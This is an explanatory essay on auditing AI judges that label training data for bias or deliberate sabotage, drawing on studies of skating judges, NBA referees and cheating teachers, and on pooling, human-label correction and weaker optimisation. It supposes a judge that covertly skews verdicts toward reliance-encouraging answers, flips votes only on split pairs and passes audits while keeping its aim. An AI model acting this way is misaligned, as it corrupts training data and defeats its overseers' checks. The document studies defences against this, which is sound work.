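A detector for known biases might also respond to an unknown one. When Xu and colleagues replaced the direction for one kind of cue with the direction for another, the scores moved 40–50% as far as with the correct direction, but several times as far as with a random one. The seven kinds of bias therefore seem to share some internal structure. It isn't known whether a deliberate bias would share it too, and a developer who rents a judge from another company usually can't see the judge's activations.

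### Skating judges and their compatriots

Researchers who study human judges usually have only the record of their decisions, which doesn't show what an honest judge would have decided. In figure skating, several judges score each performance, so researchers can compare each judge with the others instead. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports that judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges ranked the same performances. A bias of that size shows up in as few as 20–25 performances. The landlord judge's bias of two points equals only 0.04 standard deviations, so detecting it takes more than a hundred times as many observations.

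Comparing a judge's marks with those of the other judges missed most of the advantage a skater got from having a compatriot on the panel, because the other judges were biased as well. They too gave a skater higher marks when a compatriot was on the panel, possibly because judges were trading votes. The compatriot's own marks accounted for only 25–30% of the total advantage. Zitzewitz measured the total by comparing each skater's results with and without a compatriot on the panel.

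To check whether skaters simply performed better when a compatriot was judging, Zitzewitz looked at the scoring system introduced after 2002, which separates subjective marks from objective ones. Having a compatriot on the panel raised the marks for execution and overall quality but had no apparent effect on points for difficulty or deductions for falls. An auditor could make the same check on an AI judge by comparing its verdicts on tone with its verdicts on facts. Finding more bias in the verdicts on tone would help to rule out better answers as the explanation. It wouldn't establish a motive, because judges' accidental preferences for familiar writing are also stronger in matters of style.

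The favoritism continued after it was exposed. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, arguing that anonymous judges could secretly break corrupt deals. Zitzewitz compared 2,976 performances from before the change with 3,678 from just after it, and found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20%, although the increase was not statistically significant. Anonymity also made it much harder for outsiders to check individual judges.

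The people who chose the judges didn't necessarily want fair ones. In earlier work, Zitzewitz had found that national skating federations tended to select the judges with the largest past biases, while the central body that chose ski jumping judges tended to select those with the smallest.

### Basketball referees and the race of players

No second set of referees calls the same game in the NBA, the main American professional basketball league, so researchers needed a different baseline to test for bias. White players are called for more fouls per minute than black players, partly because they tend to play different roles, so that gap alone is not evidence of bias. But if referees are unbiased, the gap should stay about the same whatever their race. In the seasons that began in 2003–2006, white players were called for 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players when none of the three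 referees was white, and 0.44 more when all three were.

Those figures come from *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014), which extended an earlier study by Price and Wolfers. The table gives the paper's main estimates, which adjust for differences between individual players and referees. The bias is the number of extra fouls called on a player per 48 minutes when all the referees are of the other race rather than the player's own.

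| Seasons beginning in | Player-games | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 259,014 | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 | 93,626 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 | 94,682 | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The original bias was about 4% of all fouls. The estimate was only about three standard errors from zero, even with a quarter of a million player-games, but finding a similar bias in four new seasons made a fluke much less likely. According to Marginal Revolution's *Are NBA referees racist?* (2007), the effect was large enough to give an all-white team two extra wins in an 82-game season, other things being equal.

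According to CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees*, the league already had an observer at every game and expected officials to be able to explain each potentially controversial call. Referees could pass that kind of review even if their calls were biased overall, just as the landlord judge could defend each of its verdicts. The NBA disputed the study and produced its own analysis, but Marginal Revolution reports that three independent experts found the original more convincing.

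The study became front-page news in May 2007, and in the following four seasons the estimated bias was almost exactly zero. Pope and colleagues found no sign that the league had retrained its referees, replaced the most biased ones or changed the racial mix of crews. They think the referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The evidence that the bias disappeared completely is weaker than the estimate suggests, because the standard error allows for a remaining bias of about 0.17, nearly as large as the original, and the fall from the previous period was significant only at the 10% level. *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals* (Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, 2022) also found no overall racial bias in foul calls, which is consistent with the bias having disappeared.

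BYU News describes research by Daniel Hamermesh and colleagues in which baseball umpires' racial bias affected about one pitch in 200 but disappeared on pitches that could end a batter's turn. An auditor who examined only those pitches would have missed the bias. An audit of an AI judge could fail in the same way if it concentrated on the most consequential verdicts.

### Teachers who altered test answers

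Referees may not have known that they were biased. Teachers who change their pupils' test answers are a closer parallel to sabotage, because they cheat deliberately and have reason to hide it. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for such teachers using Chicago pupils' answers to each question on a standardized test, in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores in one year, followed by a small rise or a fall in the next. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving an identical block of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent cause. But among classes with ordinary answers, the two were almost unrelated, so they could estimate how often both would occur together by chance.

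Suppose that 5% of 1,000 classes show each sign for innocent reasons. If the signs are unrelated, only two or three classes should show both. If 40 do, about 37 of them probably involve cheating. With a more elaborate version of this calculation, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, or about 200 classes. When they altered answers themselves to test the method, it missed many cases of moderate cheating.

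In 2002 the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions about cheating teachers. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested 117 classes a few weeks after the original test, keeping the answer sheets under close guard. Jacob and Levitt had suspected cheating in 76 of these classes. The rest were a comparison group, some chosen at random and some because their scores had risen sharply without suspicious answers.

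The most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points in reading, more than a typical pupil gains in a year. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers improved slightly, and the randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points across reading and mathematics. The mathematics results were similar but less clear. The method had therefore distinguished cheating from good teaching fairly well before anyone saw the new scores.

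The retests led to investigations of 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt published before the investigations were complete, so their study doesn't show whether exposure reduced cheating. It does show that incentives affected cheating. After Chicago attached more serious consequences to low scores in 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others.

### From human judges to AI judges

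All of these studies depended on differences between the people making the decisions. Skating panels mixed judges from several countries, basketball crews changed from game to game, and most teachers showed no sign of cheating. A developer with a single AI judge has no such differences to study, and if the judge is biased, the same bias may affect all its verdicts. The developer therefore has to get a baseline from people or other models.

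The developer, however, can run experiments. It can show a judge the same pair again with one feature changed, and repeat this for thousands of pairs in a day. Price and Wolfers had to rely on twelve seasons of ordinary variation because nobody can replay a basketball game with a different refereeing crew.

Jacob and Levitt's method of combining weak signs might also work on AI judges. A developer could look for subjects on which the judge favors a trait more than other judges do and on which its activations are also unusual. Neither sign would prove much alone, but it would be suspicious if more subjects showed both than chance would produce. The method works only if the two signs are roughly unrelated in an honest judge. The developer would need to check this, because an unusual question could easily produce both.

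The referees' apparent improvement is the result least likely to carry over to AI judges. The referees probably didn't want to be biased and could change once they learned that they were. Publishing a study doesn't change an AI judge's weights, so the developer has to retrain the judge or rewrite its instructions, then audit it again. If the bias was deliberate, retraining might also teach the judge to pass the published test without removing its aim, so the new audit should include traits and subjects that weren't used in the correction.

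## What limits the damage if a bias is never found?

A developer can limit the damage from a biased judge without knowing what the judge favors. The main ways are to pool its verdicts with those of other judges, correct them against human labels, and optimize less hard. In the landlord example, these measures considerably shrink the effect on the trained assistant. However, pooling fails if the judges share the bias, human labels are expensive, and weaker optimization gives up some real improvement.

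### Adding honest judges

Suppose the landlord judge works alongside two honest judges, and the developer trains on the share of the three votes that each answer receives. The bias in the labels falls from two percentage points to about 0.67, but judging costs three times as much. Sending each pair to one of the three judges at random gives the same average bias for the cost of a single judge, though the labels are noisier.

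Under majority voting, the biased judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree. On an evenly balanced pair, two honest judges who decide independently disagree half the time, so the bias falls from two points to one. With four honest judges it falls to 0.75 points, whereas averaging would reduce it to 0.4. These figures assume that the biased judge can't predict the other votes. If it could predict which pairs would split the other judges evenly, it could reverse its verdicts on only those pairs and keep the full two-point bias.

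Using three judges doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Averaging leaves the bias at two points, and majority voting makes it worse. If each judge independently favors reliance 52% of the time, the majority favors it 53% of the time.

### How alike are judges' errors?

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

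Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer needs reference labels to know which judge is best. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

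Newer and better judges still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges built on GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Smaller open-weight judges made different mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. This larger pool had the most varied errors, but a panel of just the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was more accurate, at 93.3%.

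Asking one judge several times helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated verdicts from the same judge. Going from one vote to five raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The best evidence for pooling judges comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which measured the direction of judges' errors. Ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and their average ratings were compared with people's. Averaging the ratings of three different models, whose prompts and rating scales could also differ, cut the average size of the bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. Averaging three unrelated biases of similar size would shrink them by about 42%, so these judges' biases seem to have been largely unrelated. Adding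 a fourth or fifth judge helped only slightly.

Those results concern short sentences, and judges of advice may have more in common with each other. Measuring how often their errors coincide wouldn't reveal whether they share a small bias. Suppose two judges each err on 30% of pairs for unrelated reasons, and both also have a two-point bias toward reliance. The shared bias raises the correlation between their errors by only about 0.002, which is far too little to notice.

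*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a more general limit. In its model, judges' scores depend on the quality of an answer and on some other feature, such as its length. Different mixtures of the two can produce the same pattern of scores, so even unlimited verdicts can't show which part is quality. *CARE*, an earlier method, tries to separate the two using only the scores, but it has to make assumptions about how the judges' errors are structured.

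In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get a model to classify statements correctly without labels for the task. They found a similar problem, in that most methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent, such as a claim's political leaning, instead of its truth. Combining several detectors avoided this on a set of political claims but not on a set of online comments.

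### Correcting an average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends for saving human labels, can correct a judge's average even if nobody knows why the judge errs. It dates from a 2023 paper in *Science*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse its use with AI judges. People label a random sample of the pairs, and the developer calculates

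corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample,

where a verdict counts as 1 if it favors the answer with the trait and 0 if it doesn't.

Over a million pairs, the landlord judge chooses the reliance-encouraging answer at a rate of 0.52. Suppose that on a sample of 5,000 pairs, people choose that answer two points less often than the judge does. The corrected rate is then 0.50. Its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the sample and depends on how often people and the judge disagree. If they disagree on 26% of pairs, as two AI judges typically do, the standard error is √(0.26/5,000), or 0.0072, and the margin of error, at two standard errors, is 0.014.

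Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, if the sample is random and the human labels are sound. But at this level of disagreement the million AI verdicts add nothing, since the 5,000 human labels alone would also give 0.50, give or take 0.014. In this example the basic method gains precision only if people and the judge agree on more than about 75% of pairs. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, which reduces the margin to about 0.012. *PRECISE* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings.

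Reusing old labels to save money can spoil a correction. Another method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the rates at which a judge accepts good and bad answers. Measuring those rates on one model and applying them to the next can give wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The method divides by J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, so a mismatch between the reused rates and the true ones causes a larger error when J is small. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In that case study, applying one model's rates to both led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

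### Correcting the training itself

Correcting the average fixes the reported result, but the training labels still contain the 20,000 reversed verdicts. Replacing AI labels with human ones reduces the bias only in proportion to the number replaced. Replacing 5,000 of the million AI labels leaves a bias of 1.99 points, and replacing 100,000 leaves 1.8. To halve the bias, people would have to label 500,000 pairs.

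*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of a small human sample by correcting the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each pair in the sample, its version of DPO calculates the loss twice, once with the judge's label and once with the human one. The average difference shows how far the judge's labels distort the loss, and the method subtracts it from the loss on all the AI-labelled pairs. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them to match. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the paper reports results close to those of a model trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) takes a similar approach to image generators.

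This works without anyone having to name the trait, so it is the most direct remedy for a bias that remains unidentified. Its weakness is sampling error. With 5,000 human labels, the correction could easily be off by 1.4 points for any given trait. By the formula used earlier, an error of that size would move a trait from 50% of answers to 64% or 36% at β = 0.1, and to 94% or 6% at β = 0.02. The judge can't choose the direction of this error, so the error doesn't serve the judge's aim, but it could still leave the assistant with a strong habit that nobody wanted.

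### Adjusting for a trait that someone has named

The task is easier when the developer already suspects a particular trait. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, added length-controlled win rates in 2024 because judges tended to prefer longer answers. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

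Shin and Sala extend the idea to panels of judges and to several traits at once. They rewrite answers to change their formatting or wordiness while trying to preserve everything that matters, and have the same judges score both versions. Their method then gives less weight to whatever moves the scores. It was more accurate than the other ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 59.6% for the next best method. The judges were all fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

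These adjustments leave a preference for reliance in place unless someone adds reliance to the list of traits. They can also do harm by removing a preference that people really have. In the earlier example where honest judges mildly disliked the trait, training reduced it to 12% of answers with honest labels and 23% with biased ones. If the developer made the labels neutral about reliance, the trait would stay at 50%, which is worse than leaving the bias alone. A correction based on human labels avoids this mistake because its target is people's actual preference.

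### Optimising less hard

A larger β limits every change that training makes to the assistant, so the developer doesn't need to know which trait the judge favors. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the share of answers that encourage reliance after training from 98% to 69%.

Weaker optimisation also reduces the improvements the developer wants, especially those that people prefer only slightly. If people really prefer some trait 60% of the time, training at β = 0.1 still raises it from 50% to 98% of answers. But training amplifies a slight preference that people hold exactly as much as a false one of the same size, so the developer can't weaken one without weakening the other. To keep the two-point bias from pushing reliance above 55%, the developer would need a β of about 0.4, at which even the 60% preference would reach only 73%. Weaker optimisation is therefore worthwhile when the improvements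 the developer wants are large compared with the biases it fears.

If training happens in rounds, the developer should also keep the original model as the reference throughout, because otherwise small changes in each round add up to a large one.

The table shows the calculated effect of several arrangements on a trait that starts in 50% of answers, assuming the human labelers and the other judges are honest unless otherwise stated.

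| Source of labels | Bias in the labels | Trait after training, β = 0.1 | Trait after training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biased judge | 2.0 points | 69% | 98% |
| One biased judge, with 10% human labels | 1.8 points | 67% | 97% |
| Majority of three judges, one biased | 1.0 point | 60% | 88% |
| Average of three judges, one biased | 0.7 points | 57% | 79% |
| Majority of three judges, all biased | 3.0 points | 77% | over 99% |

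Strong optimisation undoes much of the benefit of pooling judges. The trait spreads further under the average of three judges at β = 0.02 than under the biased judge alone at β = 0.1.

### Limiting what the judge knows and what it trains

It takes almost no effort to hide from the judge who wrote an answer and what the verdict is for. This removes the effect of labels such as "your own selection", and withholds the kind of information that led judges to give false labels in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues. It does little against a judge that prefers answers that encourage reliance, because the judge can recognize them from the text. A capable judge may also guess that its verdicts will train a model, since that is a common use for them.

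Developers can also avoid using a judge to train its own successors. In the earlier calculation, three rounds of training on the same biased judge's verdicts raised the trait from 50% to 92%. If honest judges label the data for two of the three rounds, it rises only to 69%. Training on verdicts from an honest judge with no preference about reliance doesn't change the trait, so switching judges slows the spread but doesn't reverse it. A company that switches may have to give up its best judge or rely on another company's model. Even that model may not be independent, because leading models share many errors.

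Human evaluation of the finished assistant is the last chance to catch a problem before release. A simple preference test could miss the change completely, because people who find the two landlord answers equally good will choose the new assistant half the time, however often it encourages reliance. Evaluators therefore need to describe how the assistant behaves, not just say whether they like it. Once somebody asks about reliance, a fairly small sample of answers is enough to show the change. The developer must also be willing to act on vague complaints. OpenAI received such complaints about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o but released it anyway.

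### Why blocking single verdicts helps little

The usual defence against a concentrated failure is to stop the action. If an AI agent tries to delete a database, an automated monitor can hold the command until a person approves it. A few minutes of review may prevent a disaster, so the developer can tolerate many false alarms. This defence is much less useful against diffuse sabotage, because blocking one biased verdict about a landlord prevents almost no harm.

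The developer could instead have people judge a whole class of pairs. In the landlord example, having them judge all 230,000 contested pairs would eliminate any bias that the AI judge had confined to those pairs. At five minutes each, that would take about 19,000 hours. Discarding the contested pairs would take much less time and remove the same bias, but the assistant would then learn nothing from the closest questions of taste.

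Both approaches use disagreement between judges to find contested pairs, so they miss errors that the judges share. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Shared errors can pass into training. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of their data, then trained small models on labels that had passed a test of agreement between judges. With 20% or more of the data corrupted, the models separated good answers from bad ones less clearly, although any change in how often they preferred the right answer was too small to establish.

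The safeguards against diffuse sabotage are also weak against a concentrated failure. A larger β doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database, and a small sample of human labels will almost certainly miss one flagrantly wrong verdict. Majority voting is an exception, because two honest judges can outvote a biased third on flagrant cases as well as close ones.

### When to delegate matters of taste

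How much protection a judge needs depends first on how the developer will use its verdicts. A two-point bias shifts the reported difference between two models by at most two points, but training on the verdicts can amplify the bias many times over. A modest sample of human labels is a reasonable check on an AI judge's report about tone, but a developer should require more checks before training on the same verdicts.

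The damage also depends on whether anyone can measure the result without relying on the judge or closely related models. Length is easy to measure, and people can usually agree on whether an answer encourages reliance. Whether an assistant gives wise advice over several years is much harder to establish. Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing has corrected mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. If the only evidence that training worked is a better score from the judge that supplied the labels, the developer has no independent evidence.

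Finally, the developer should ask how it would undo a mistake. It can reissue a report, and it can retrain an assistant if it has kept the labels and the old model. But by then a habit may have spread to newer models, as the habit of mentioning goblins spread to GPT-5.5. Retraining also doesn't help people who have spent months learning to depend on an assistant. Bowkis and colleagues argue that learning from mistakes is unsafe when the first serious one could be catastrophic.

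By these standards, an AI judge is a sensible choice for picking the friendlier of two draft greetings, since anyone can read the winner and change it later. A developer could also use AI judges for the landlord labels, but it should draw them from different families, correct them with human labels, keep β fairly high and have people check the assistant for reliance before each release. An AI judge is a poor choice for deciding which values the next judge should have, because its verdicts train a model, few people could measure the result independently, and the new judge would pass any mistake on to every assistant it helped to train.
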